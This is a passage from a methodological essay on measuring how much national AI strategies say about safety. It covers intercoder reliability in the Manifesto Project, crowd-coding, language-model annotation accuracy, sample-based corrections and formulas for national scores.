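To compare the two methods, the team used scanned manifestos in which Manifesto Project coders had marked the splits and written the codes in the margins. This gave them 8,481 coded quasi-sentences, recorded under the rules in Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011), *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*. They couldn't reproduce the published data exactly, partly because the number of codes in the margin quite often didn't match the number of units marked in the text. Some of the splits also looked arbitrary. One coder treated an Australian sentence about "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability" as a single unit on the environment,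 though it could just as well have been two units, one of them on productivity.

Däubler and colleagues concluded that natural sentences are valid units. They were concerned with totals for whole documents, where losing a few distinctions within sentences matters little. Most researchers who use the project's data have nevertheless kept its way of splitting text. *Strategies for political-statement segmentation*, a 2025 paper on teaching computers to do the splitting, describes the practice as still prevalent.

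The result may not hold for coding AI safety in government strategies. Strategies often mention safety in a list, as in the promise that AI must be fair, respect privacy and be safe for everyone. If coders have to give that sentence one code, the codebook's tie-break rule will usually decide whether it counts as safety, fairness or privacy. Economic policy has this problem less because it fills whole paragraphs of a manifesto.

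### Many readers in place of one expert

Benoit and colleagues instead tried a simpler scheme with more readers. They used 18,263 sentences from the manifestos of Britain's three main parties at six elections between 1987 and 2010. Readers first decided whether a sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They then placed each economic or social policy sentence on a five-point scale, from left to right for economic policy and from liberal to conservative for social policy. The team dropped the 56 categories because experts had applied them unreliably, and because explaining them clearly to untrained people around the world would have been impossible.

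The team first had four to six experts (academics and graduate students in political science) code every sentence. The experts had only three labels to choose from, but all six chose the same one for just about 35% of the 5,444 sentences from 1987 and 1997.

The paper nonetheless reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93 for this step, which cannot be right for these votes. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, and the paper's table of the experts' votes implies that any two of them agreed on about 68% of sentences. Chance would produce about 41% agreement, which makes kappa roughly 0.46. The paper reports a kappa of 0.56 for whether a sentence leaned left, right or neither way, and 0.41 for the full five-point scale. Those two values and the recalculated 0.46 all fall in the "moderate" band, even though the coders were trained and their scheme was much simpler than the Manifesto Project's.

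Scores for whole manifestos were much more reliable than the coding of individual sentences, because errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out over hundreds of sentences. The experts' scores for the 18 manifestos correlated with independent surveys in which political scientists placed the parties from their own knowledge, at 0.91 for economic policy and 0.82 for social policy.

Then the team gave the same task to 1,488 online workers in 49 countries, who made 215,107 judgments. Each worker saw a sentence with two more on either side for context, without being told which manifesto it came from. The workers' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on economic policy and 0.92 on social policy, and also showed Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. Five judgments per sentence were enough for stable results.

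This is a strong result, but part of the match between workers and experts comes from how the workers were selected. Workers had to code eight out of ten test sentences correctly to get the job, and were removed if their accuracy later fell below 80%. The experts had all agreed on how to code the test sentences, so the procedure selected workers who read the easy sentences as experts do.

The manifestos also differed a great deal from one another. Labour and the Conservatives were so far apart on economic policy in 1987 that even a noisy measure can distinguish their manifestos. Most AI strategies contain similar language about responsible AI, so a ranking of governments on safety would often depend on small differences that the same amount of noise could reverse.

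Averaging also works less well on subjects that take up little space. The experts gave about 38% of their labels to economic policy and 11% to social policy, and the crowd's estimates were less certain for social policy. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of social policy sentences and to greater disagreement over what counted as social. A national strategy may contain only a few sentences on AI safety in the narrow sense, which would leave few labels over which errors could average out.

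### The project's replies and reforms

The project already had safeguards when Mikhaylov and colleagues ran their experiment. Volkens told new coders to take a reliability test and wait for the supervisor's reply before coding a real manifesto. Coders with especially poor results received corrections and repeated the test. When coders couldn't decide on a category, they contacted the supervisor, who decided from an English translation of the sentence. Coders also kept a written record of every choice the handbook didn't cover.

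The project's published reliability figure is less reassuring. According to Benoit, it was the correlation between the category percentages in a coder's training test and those in the official coding. Two people can get the same percentages by marking different sentences. If the two coders in the 200-sentence example had each marked 20 sentences, with none in common, both would report that safety made up 10% of the text, but their kappa would be −0.11.

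There is also a reasonable argument for the project, which is that its users want to know how much a party emphasises welfare or defence, and errors that cancel out within a document don't affect that measure. In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, project researchers McDonald and Budge defend its estimates as robust and valid across a wide range of uses. They accept that the data contain error, and argue that one of the two existing assessments of that error strongly overstates the data's reliability while the other understates it. They propose a new method for estimating reliability.

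Critics and defenders therefore both came to treat each score as an estimate with a margin of error. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov had published standard errors for the project's scores in 2009, and the web page *CMP Random Error Estimates* recommends including them in any research that uses the data. These standard errors reflect variation in how the text is written, before anyone codes it. A party with the same views could have produced a slightly different manifesto, just as a ministry could have drafted a slightly different strategy. Coders' mistakes add further error. None of the main comparisons of AI strategies reports a margin of error for its country results.

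The project's codebook had grown to 143 fine-grained categories by 2023, according to *Additive manifesto decomposition* (2023). Many of the additions are probably subcategories, which the 2002 handbook requires coders to nest inside the original 56 so that researchers can combine them again. According to the handbook, trained coders tend to create too many subcategories. They had created more than 80 for the new democracies of eastern Europe and elsewhere, and the project merged 30 of them back into the main categories because they were almost empty.

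The project had a good reason to be slow to change its categories, because doing so would break a series covering decades of elections. Benoit calls this conflict between the best codebook design and keeping new data comparable with the old the "Big Problem" of such work. Researchers who code AI strategies have no long series to protect yet, so they can still choose a short list of clearly separated categories. That will become harder once someone publishes an annual ranking.

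### High agreement with wrong answers

Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to how researchers use agreement statistics in general. Typically, two assistants code a sample, and if their agreement is too low, the researcher rewrites the categories and tries again. Once agreement reaches about 70 to 80%, the researcher stops and ignores the remaining disagreement. Grimmer and colleagues argue that ignoring it is unsafe at any level short of near-perfect agreement.

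They prove that two coders who agree on a share *a* of the documents can have an average accuracy of at most (1 + *a*)/2. The coders reach this maximum only if both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree. In the 200-sentence example, agreement of 92% allows an average accuracy of up to 96%. It doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two coders can make the same mistake. With more than two categories, they could agree on every document and be wrong about all of them.

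In a numerical example from Grimmer and colleagues, 70% of documents belong to the first of two categories. One coder is right 80% of the time and puts 62% of the documents there. The other is right 90% of the time and puts 66% there. Both figures are too low, so their average, 64%, is too low as well, and adding a third coder of the same kind wouldn't help. Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single figure. On the optimistic assumption that the coders are as accurate as their agreement allows, the range is about 70 to 76%, which excludes the 64% average.

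Their method depends on that assumption, and a researcher who doubts it will get a much wider range, but the criticism doesn't depend on it. Two pairs of coders marking the 200 sentences can illustrate this. In the first pair, each coder marks 20 sentences, and 12 of these are the same, as before. In the second pair, one coder marks 20 sentences and the other marks the same 20 and 20 more. Kappa is 0.56 for the first pair and 0.62 for the second. But both coders in the first pair give the strategy a safety score of 10%, while those in the second give it 10% and 20%, so the pair with the higher kappa gives the less certain score.

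Some disagreement between coders is random, and some is systematic, as when one coder has a broader idea of safety than another. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) gives separate measures for the two, to be read alongside alpha. The distinction is worth adopting for AI strategies because "AI safety" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and coders who use different meanings will disagree systematically.

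Automated coding doesn't remove the problem. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.90 for the stance of each statement in a check of 1,942 coded statements by Russia and other parties at meetings, but cautions that such high agreement can't rule out errors that the models share.

### Coders who know whose text they are reading

Manifesto coders usually know which party wrote the text. They might read a sentence on border control as hostile to immigrants if it comes from a far-right party, but as neutral if it comes from a liberal one. Critics have raised this as a possible bias in the Manifesto Project's data, and the thesis *Using Language Models to evaluate annotation bias in the Manifesto Project Corpus* looks for it.

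The experts' scores in the crowd-coding study are some evidence against a large effect. The experts coded all 18 manifestos in order, and about a year later coded the sentences again in random order with the source removed. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.98. But these were political scientists reading British manifestos, and they could probably recognise many Labour or Conservative sentences without a label. The workers abroad are a better test, because most of them probably didn't know the parties' programmes well, and their scores were still close to the experts'.

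The same worry has arisen about scores for whole countries. *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data* describes a dispute over the worldwide decline in democracy ratings. Little and Meng argued in 2024 that the decline could come from raters becoming more pessimistic, and pointed to more objective indicators. Knutsen and colleagues answered that those indicators also depend on human decisions and can be just as biased.

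National AI strategies are more exposed to this than British manifestos. A coder who knows that Britain has an institute for testing advanced AI may read a vague British sentence about "safe AI" as a reference to severe harm, but read the same words in another country's strategy as a platitude. The score would then partly reflect what the coder knows the government has done. If a researcher later found that scores predict government action, part of that success would come from the coder's knowledge rather than from the text.

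Hiding the country from coders as a precaution would be difficult because strategies name their ministries, cities and research programmes on almost every page. Researchers would have to replace these names with neutral ones and present the sentences in random order, as Benoit and colleagues did. An easier check would be to code a sample of sentences with and without the names and see whether the safety scores change.

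### Category borders and translation in AI strategies

The manifesto experiments concern broad, familiar subjects such as the economy. A safety category would overlap more with related ones, such as ethics, security, trust, regulation and research funding. Codebooks for AI strategies could use tie-break rules like the Manifesto Project's. For instance, a sentence on testing for severe harm could count as safety even when it also announces spending. Such a rule would make coders agree more, and it would also determine, before anyone reads a strategy, whether a funded testing institute adds to a country's safety score.

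Safety is also a goal that governments are unlikely to oppose in writing. The manifesto scheme has separate categories for supporting and opposing the military, but only one for peace, because no party is against it. Coders of AI strategies will likewise have to judge whether a passage is emphatic or specific enough to count, which is harder than telling support from opposition. Volkens instructs coders to record what a statement says and not to infer where it may lead. To separate real promises from rhetoric in AI strategies, a researcher would have to let coders make such inferences.

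These judgments are fragile when the category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark only four sentences in a 200-sentence strategy as being about severe harm. If they share two of the four, their raw agreement is 98% and kappa is 0.49. If they share three, kappa is 0.74. Because one more shared sentence changes the result from "moderate" to "substantial", researchers would learn almost nothing from an agreement test on one strategy. They would need to pool many strategies or pick extra passages that mention safety.

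The project mostly avoided translation problems because its coders are country specialists who read each manifesto in the original language, and only doubtful sentences go to the supervisor in English. Teams comparing AI strategies are usually too small to do this. Faveri and Bhasin coded only strategies they could read in English, and Singh and colleagues relied on machine translation. The German word *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* can each mean safety or security, so a translator who picks one has in effect made the coding decision.

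Hiring a native reader for each country would solve this, but it would make differences between countries hard to separate from differences between coders. If one person codes all the German texts and another all the Spanish ones, an apparent difference between Germany and Spain may come from the coders. The Danish manifestos show how far one country's data can diverge. Hansen (2008), in *Back to the archives?*, found that on average nearly a third of their content had been left out as impossible to code. To separate the effects of country and coder, every coder would also have to code a few of the same strategies, in English if necessary, so that habitually strict or generous coders could be identified.

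## How well language models code policy documents

A language model can apply one codebook to every strategy in its original language, which a small team of coders cannot do. It is also cheap enough that a researcher can recode hundreds of strategies whenever the codebook changes. The accuracy of the codes depends a good deal on the number of categories and on whether their names match their definitions.

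### From prompt to label

The researcher splits a document into units and sends each one to the model with the codebook and usually a few examples. The prompt asks for one label per unit in a fixed format, so that a program can count the labels. People then code some of the same units, and the researcher compares their labels with the model's.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, by researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute, includes the prompt they used. For every activity that a policy document describes, the model must choose exactly one of 15 categories, record the excerpts it relied on, and rate its confidence from 0 to 1. If its confidence is below 0.6, it must also name the next-best category. Readers can use the excerpts to check a code without going through the whole document.

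### Fifty-six categories in 32 languages

Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, tested models on the Manifesto Project's coding scheme. They took 150,000 quasi-sentences from 513 manifestos, published in 48 countries between 2018 and 2025, and treated the project's codes as the correct answers. Four cheap models coded all of them, and four stronger models from the same companies coded a subset of 30,000. The table gives the results for that subset. An exact match means that the model chose the same category as the project's coder. A domain match means only that the two categories belong to the same one of seven broad domains, such as the economy or welfare.

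| Model | Exact match | Domain match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 34% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen Flash | 31% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 38% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 53% |

Even the best model disagreed with the project's coder about half the time, but trained people disagree with the project too. Li and Fang recalculated the results of Mikhaylov and colleagues' experiment and found that coders matched the official code on 47% of the British units and 60% of the New Zealand ones. Li and Fang tested the models on different texts, with more units from rare categories than manifestos normally contain, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They also ran most tests at low reasoning settings and showed the models each quasi-sentence without the text around it.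 A researcher coding only a hundred strategies could use higher settings and include the surrounding text.

The models had the most trouble telling neighbouring categories apart. When Li and Fang told the four cheap models the correct domain and listed only the categories within it, exact matches rose to only 50% to 55%. On a separate subset, ManifestoBERTa, a smaller model that the Manifesto Project trained on its own coded texts, matched 52% of codes, compared with 34% for the best of the cheap models. ManifestoBERTa evidently learned some conventions from examples that a short prompt doesn't convey. To train a similar model for AI strategies, researchers would first have to code a collection of examples by hand.

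The four cheap models did about as well on non-English texts as on English ones. Three did very slightly better on the non-English texts, and Mistral's did 3 points worse. The mix of countries and subjects differs between languages, so this doesn't prove that the models handle every language equally well, but it is a good sign for coding strategies without translating them.

Individual codes can also change while overall accuracy stays nearly the same. When Li and Fang raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 0.7, accuracy changed by less than a point, but between 24% and 36% of the codes changed. Reversing the order of the categories within each domain changed 24% of GPT-5.4-nano's codes but moved its accuracy by only 0.3 points. In a strategy with five sentences on AI safety, changes like these could easily double or halve the score.

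### One yes-or-no question at a time

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion using simpler tasks. They chose one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy or gun control, and randomly sampled 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers answered the questions using the same codebooks.

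Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the human coders averaged only 0.28, and the same twelve models had an alpha with them between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers conclude that recent models and attentive people are about equally good at this kind of coding.

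The human standard was low, though. The three coders had no training and didn't discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information the models lacked. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. A model that matches people at an alpha of 0.28 is not coding reliably, because the people weren't either.

Their most useful result for anyone coding AI strategies is that a clearer codebook raised agreement among human coders. Models and people tended to disagree on the same texts, which suggests that unclear texts or rules caused much of the disagreement. The researchers therefore added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the codebook for one study, on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with them.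 Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. A codebook that says only "AI safety", without choosing between the narrow and broad senses, has the same kind of gap as the original codebook in that study.

These results are compatible with Li and Fang's because the tasks differ. The Manifesto Project's scheme requires coders to choose among 56 categories for each unit, with boundaries set by decades of project conventions, whereas Nakamura and colleagues asked about one concept at a time. Coding strategies for severe AI risks would be more like the second task if researchers asked about those risks separately, rather than making coders choose between them and ethics, security or research funding. But severe risks would still be a rare category, and in four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, human coders' alpha stayed below 0.45.

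### How the choice of model and prompt changes a conclusion

Researchers usually code texts to test a claim, for example that richer countries write more about safety. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to the wrong conclusion about such claims. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, with several wordings of each prompt, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions from the model labels with those from the human labels.

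Even the most capable models reached the wrong conclusion on about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest models did so on about half. In most of these errors, the models' labels failed to show a real difference. "Hacking" means reaching a false conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intends it. It would be easy to do deliberately. Where no real difference existed, some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one for 94% of the hypotheses. Where a real difference existed, some combination reversed its direction in 68% of cases.

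Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in error, and no style of prompt was reliably better than another. But any change of wording changes some labels, and a few changed labels can flip a close result. Error rates approached 70% for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance. Baumann and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably lower today. But label accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in their data, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

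A reasonable change to a prompt can also push totals in one direction. In *Framing Migration*, Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) had a model label statements in the British parliament as showing solidarity with migrants, opposition to them, a mixture or neither. A second prompt asked for the final intent of the mixed statements, without offering "mixed" as an answer, and most of them moved to the opposition side. The researchers explain that British politicians often present restrictive proposals in sympathetic language. Government strategies are also full of mixed sentences, such as a promise to keep AI safe without slowing innovation, and a similar second prompt could move many of them into or out of a safety score.

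### Models applied to AI laws and policies

The largest project of this kind maps documents in the AGORA archive to the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. AGORA covers only documents that directly address AI and leaves out most general laws that also apply to AI, such as financial or medical regulation. Mylius and colleagues had five models and six human reviewers rate the same six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the rest. In the latest version, the model has rated more than 1,000 documents on each of the repository's 24 narrower risk categories. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, and 3 means it clearly describes measures against the risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

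Six documents are too few to establish how accurate these scores are. With 24 risks, they give 144 ratings per reviewer, but most documents mention few risks, so only a handful of those ratings could show whether the model finds a rare risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's project page, *MIT AI Governance Map*, describes a systematic validation study as still in progress, with spot-checks in the meantime, so the accuracy of the full mapping against human coders is not yet known.

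The model tends to overstate coverage by crediting documents with addressing a risk when they merely contain governance-related language, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The error is worst for "governance failure", the category for ways oversight can break down. The scoring rules explicitly exclude documents that set up an oversight committee without explaining how it might fail. The category still ranked among the most covered in the whole archive, and the Initiative told readers of an earlier dashboard not to rely on that finding. National strategies also devote many pages to committees, frameworks and coordination, so the same model would probably overstate their attention to risk.

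*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the mapping to study 684 US federal documents and counts passing mentions separately from detailed treatment. Security weaknesses in AI systems appear in 332 of the documents, but only 73 of these received the top score. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe measures in detail. Separating mentions from detailed treatment, which most codings of national strategies can't do, brings a score somewhat closer to measuring commitment. But the rubric also gives longer passages higher scores. The testing institute in the invented passage has a budget and a task but takes up only one sentence, so it would probably score 2, the same as a vague remark about dangerous AI.

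Other teams leave the final decision to people. For *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), GPT-5.4 proposed codes for whole governance documents, including reports by US state task forces, and reviewers then checked that each quotation appeared in the document and supported the code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also used models to extract provisions, and assigned a risk code only where a specific passage justified it. These checks remove invented quotations and far-fetched codes, but they can't find passages the model overlooked unless someone also reads the parts of the document it left uncoded.

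Only the Japanese researchers compared model judgments of AI safety documents with expert ones in any detail, and they tested only one step of the process. Five models scored how similar the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda was to each of nine other documents, from 0 to 5 in each of the 15 categories. Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the nine, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan. The experts' scores were mostly within about a point of one another, while the models' scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, a large gap on a six-level scale. The experts also worked from the models' summaries, so any passage left out of the summaries would have been missing for everyone. A single model, ChatGPT-5.2, had selected and categorised the passages beforehand, and nobody measured how well it did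 this.

### Errors that repeat

At a temperature of zero, a model will give almost the same codes each time it codes a document, so kappa between two runs would be near 1 even if the model mistook every sentence about a committee for a sentence about risk.

This is why extra runs don't help the way extra readers did in Benoit and colleagues' crowd-coding experiment, where many errors cancelled out. Averaging more labels doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction.

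When a category is rare, even a low false-positive rate can distort its count. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences concern severe AI risks. A model correctly marks 18 of them but also wrongly marks 3% of the other 980, which is 29 sentences. It labels 969 sentences correctly, an accuracy of about 97%, but it marks 47 sentences as concerning severe risks, more than twice the true number.

Li and Fang found an error of this kind. The Manifesto Project has one category for opposition to economic growth and another for environmental protection. The most common mistake for all eight models was coding anti-growth units as environmental protection. The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models did this with 60% to 64% of the anti-growth units, compared with 38% to 51% for their cheaper versions. The prompt gave the categories' titles but not the handbook's full definitions, so the stronger models may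 have followed the ordinary meaning of the words more consistently. Whichever model a researcher picked, a party's opposition to growth would look far weaker than the project's coders had judged it.

For the same reason, agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each put at least 60% of the anti-growth units in the environment category, they gave the same wrong code to at least 20% of those units, and probably to many more. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they are likely to interpret words like "safe" and "trustworthy" in similar ways. The Japanese researchers recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

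Disagreement between models is more informative. In Nakamura and colleagues' data, the models were about three times as divided on texts that split the human coders as on texts where the humans were unanimous. A researcher can therefore start human review with the sentences on which models disagree, and use them to find gaps in the codebook.

### Correcting the count from a hand-coded sample

The remedy for one-sided errors is to measure them. Researchers hand-code a random sample of the units, see how far the model's labels differ from theirs, and adjust the total accordingly. This approach is called design-based supervised learning. The name reflects the fact that it relies on the design of the sample, which the researcher controls, and not on any assumption about the model. Each unit gets an adjusted value:

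adjusted value = model label + (human label − model label) / probability of being in the sample

For units outside the sample, the adjusted value is the model label. The corrected share is the average of the adjusted values, and it is correct on average over repeated random samples, however bad the model is. Nakamura and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how many texts in a collection are ambiguous.

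Suppose a model marks 120 of a strategy's 1,000 sentences as about AI safety in the narrow sense, a score of 12%. A researcher draws 200 of the 1,000 sentences at random and codes them by hand.

| In the sample of 200 | Human: safety | Human: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model: safety | 14 | 12 |
| Model: not safety | 2 | 172 |

Each sampled sentence represents five in the whole strategy, so the 12 that the model wrongly marked represent 60, and the two it missed represent 10. The corrected count is 120 − 60 + 10 = 70, or 7% of the strategy. The uncorrected score was 5 points too high.

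The corrected estimate has a margin of error because another random sample would have given a slightly different answer. Here the 95% range is about 4% to 10%. The hand-coded sample alone gives 16 of 200, or 8%, with a margin barely wider. The model's labels add almost no precision because it made almost as many mistakes in the sample as there were safety sentences. If it had made only four mistakes, missing two safety sentences and wrongly flagging two others, the margin would have been less than 2 points instead of about 3.

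When the category is rare, a researcher can use the hand-coding effort better by sampling some sentences at a higher rate than others. The formula allows this as long as the researcher knows each sentence's chance of selection. In the example, someone could hand-code all 120 sentences that the model marked, which would identify every false alarm, and a random 100 of the other 880. But each missed sentence found among those 100 would represent almost nine, so the estimate of how many the model missed would still be rough.

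Baumann and colleagues tested this correction and similar ones. The corrections reduced false findings to the expected rate, but they increased by up to 60 percentage points the share of real differences that the analysis missed. Using 100 human labels and no model labels produced false findings about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for a mixture of human and model labels without correction. For a researcher who mainly wants to avoid a false claim about governments, a small hand-coded sample may be better than a large automated one.

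The method also treats the human labels as correct. Nakamura and colleagues dispute this for texts that can fairly be read in two ways, and propose reporting a range instead. If 5% of a strategy's sentences are clearly about safety and another 3% could reasonably be coded as safety or not, the score is between 5% and 8%.

Correcting the model's errors takes more hand-coding when the goal is to compare countries. If the model overstated every country's score by 5 points, the ranking would stay the same. But the error more likely varies with the style of the document, and the model would overstate the score of a strategy with long chapters on committees and frameworks more than that of a terse one. A single hand-coded sample pooled across all the countries would correct the average score but not these differences. Correcting the ranking requires a sample from every country, and at 200 sentences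 each, a comparison of 50 strategies would take 10,000 hand-coded sentences.

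## From coded sentences to a national score

Even when every sentence is coded correctly, a researcher has to turn the counts into one number per country, and the choice of formula can reverse a ranking. The three formulas below use the same counts, where S is the number of sentences that support safety measures, D is the number that oppose them, and N is the total number of sentences in the document.

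- Salience: S / N
- Net share: (S − D) / N
- Log ratio: ln((S + 0.5) / (D + 0.5))

The Manifesto Project uses the net share for its left-right score, with right-wing and left-wing units in place of S and D. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) proposed the log ratio as a replacement. The added 0.5 keeps the formula defined when a count is zero and makes the score more stable when counts are small.

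Three invented strategies of 400 sentences each come out in a different order under each formula.

| Strategy | For | Against | Salience | Net share | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10% | 7.5% | 1.35 |
| B | 36 | 4 | 9% | 8% | 2.09 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 7.5% | 7% | 2.50 |

Government A leads on salience, B on net share and C on the log ratio. If A adds a 400-sentence annex on skills, its salience falls from 10% to 5% and its net share from 7.5% to 3.75%, which puts it last on both. Its log ratio stays at 1.35, because the annex contains no sentences for or against safety measures.

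One argument for letting the annex affect the score comes from the Manifesto Project, whose founders held that parties mostly endorse the same goals and differ in how much space they give each one. On that view, a party that spends half its manifesto on skills has given safety a lower priority. The argument is weaker for government strategies, because a ministry can attach an annex without cutting anything else. Lowe and colleagues measure attention separately, as ln((S + D + 1) / N), and report it alongside the log ratio. Adding the annex to strategy A lowers attention from −2.06 to −2.75 because safety now takes up less of the document, but the government's position is unchanged.

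Their other reason for using a logarithm is that each repetition adds less than the one before. If a party's manifesto had 50 sentences for European integration and 20 against, a reader would hardly notice one more against. If it had 10 for and 4 against, one more against might look like a change of policy. The log ratio changes by about 0.05 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

Lowe and colleagues also compared the formulas with expert surveys of party positions. On narrow subjects such as traditional morality, net shares bunched near zero even where the experts saw large differences, while log ratios rose roughly in line with the experts' scores. Benoit (2009) writes in *Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text* that the net share "works OK" for the left-right score "but poorly for everything else". AI safety in the narrow sense takes up even less of most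 strategies than morality does of most manifestos, so its net shares would probably bunch near zero too.

### What counts as a sentence against safety

The log ratio needs sentences both for and against a goal, but governments rarely oppose AI safety in writing. Lowe and colleagues faced the same problem with environmental protection. As an example of opposition, they cite a 1988 manifesto in which Denmark's Liberal Party wrote that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors. The party objected to the cost of protecting the environment, not to the goal itself. Codebooks for AI strategies could likewise record sentences that oppose particular safety measures, such as "We will remove testing requirements that delay new models."

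For their environmental scale, Lowe and colleagues also counted sentences in favour of productivity as the opposing side. Copying that choice here would be a mistake, because a government can fund computing centres and safety tests in the same budget, and praise for one is not evidence of reluctance about the other. If strategy A also has 200 sentences on growth and a researcher adds them to D, the strategy's log ratio drops from 1.35 to −1.65.

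With the stricter definition, many strategies will have no sentences against safety measures. The log ratio then becomes ln(2S + 1), which depends only on the number of safety sentences. A 400-sentence strategy with 8 of them scores 2.83, and a 1,600-sentence strategy with 32 scores 4.17, although safety sentences make up 2% of both. One opposing sentence would lower the shorter strategy's score from 2.83 to 1.73. An older formula, (S − D) / (S + D), doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the maximum score of 1 to every strategy without opposing sentences, whether it has five safety sentences or 500. For most AI strategies, a researcher would do better to report S, D and N themselves.

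In *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, Däubler and Benoit fit a statistical model to the category counts to estimate how strongly each category is associated with left or right, instead of assigning categories to sides in advance. The same could be done with AI strategies, but the main difference the model found between them might reflect their year or region and have little to do with safety.

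### How coding errors shrink the gaps

So far the codes have been correct. Suppose instead that coders catch 70% of the safety sentences and wrongly tag 5% of all the others. The share they report is then

observed share = 0.70 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

A strategy in which 10% of sentences are about safety scores 11.5%, with 7% from real safety sentences and 4.5% from false tags. A strategy with a true share of 5% scores 8.25%. The first government devoted twice as large a share of its strategy to safety as the second, but its score is only about 40% higher. A government that never mentioned safety would score 5% from false tags alone.

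With these error rates, every gap between countries shrinks to 65% of its true size. True shares below about 14% come out too high, and those above it come out too low. A researcher who knows the rates, from a misclassification matrix or a hand-coded sample, can correct the measured share by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.65.

That correction fails if the coders' error rates differ between documents. If long chapters on committees led the coders to wrongly tag 10% of the second strategy's other sentences instead of 5%, its measured share of safety sentences would be 13%, although its true share is 5%. It would then score higher than the other government's strategy, which has twice the true share but a measured share of 11.5%.

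Coding errors also affect the log ratio. If coders misclassify one in ten of strategy A's safety sentences on each side, they will count 37 for and 13 against, and the log ratio will fall from 1.35 to 1.02. The opposing count is small, so a few misclassified sentences change it a great deal.

### One draft out of many

A share also has a sampling error, for which the usual formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

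where p is the share. For strategy A it is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 7% to 13%. A rare subject fares worse. If 4 of 200 sentences concern severe AI risks, the share is 2%, and the Wilson interval, a method suited to small counts, runs from 0.8% to 5%.

Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, treat the published text as one of many that the same authors could have written. On this view, the text is a sample even when the researcher has read all of it.

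Benoit and his co-authors estimated the size of this variation by resampling. A computer draws sentences at random from the coded manifesto, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new text of the same length. It scores that text and repeats the process many times, and the spread of the scores gives the margin of error. The British Conservatives' 1997 manifesto has a left-right score of 25.7, with a 95% range of 20.7 to 31.4. Benoit reports that manifestos vary from 5 to 5,000 units, and the scores of short ones are far less certain.

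The ranking of the three invented strategies is unreliable for the same reason. The standard error of a log ratio is approximately √(1/(S + 0.5) + 1/(D + 0.5)), which is 0.35 for strategy A and 0.66 for strategy C. C's lead over A is 1.15, give or take 1.46, so the two governments may hold the same position.

Coding errors make such comparisons harder still. With 400 sentences per document, true shares of 10% and 5% differ by 5 points, give or take 3.6, and a researcher could report that gap with some confidence. The misclassification described above shrinks the gap to 3.25 points, give or take 4.1, which could easily be chance.

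Even these margins are probably too narrow for government strategies, because the formulas treat each sentence as a separate decision, while drafters write in sections. If the text came in blocks of ten sentences, each block on one subject, 400 sentences would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and strategy A's margin would widen from 3 points to about 9. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole sections. Resampling won't reveal deliberate exaggeration, though, because a ministry that wanted to sound more careful than it was would do so in every draft.

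### Coding the strength of a promise

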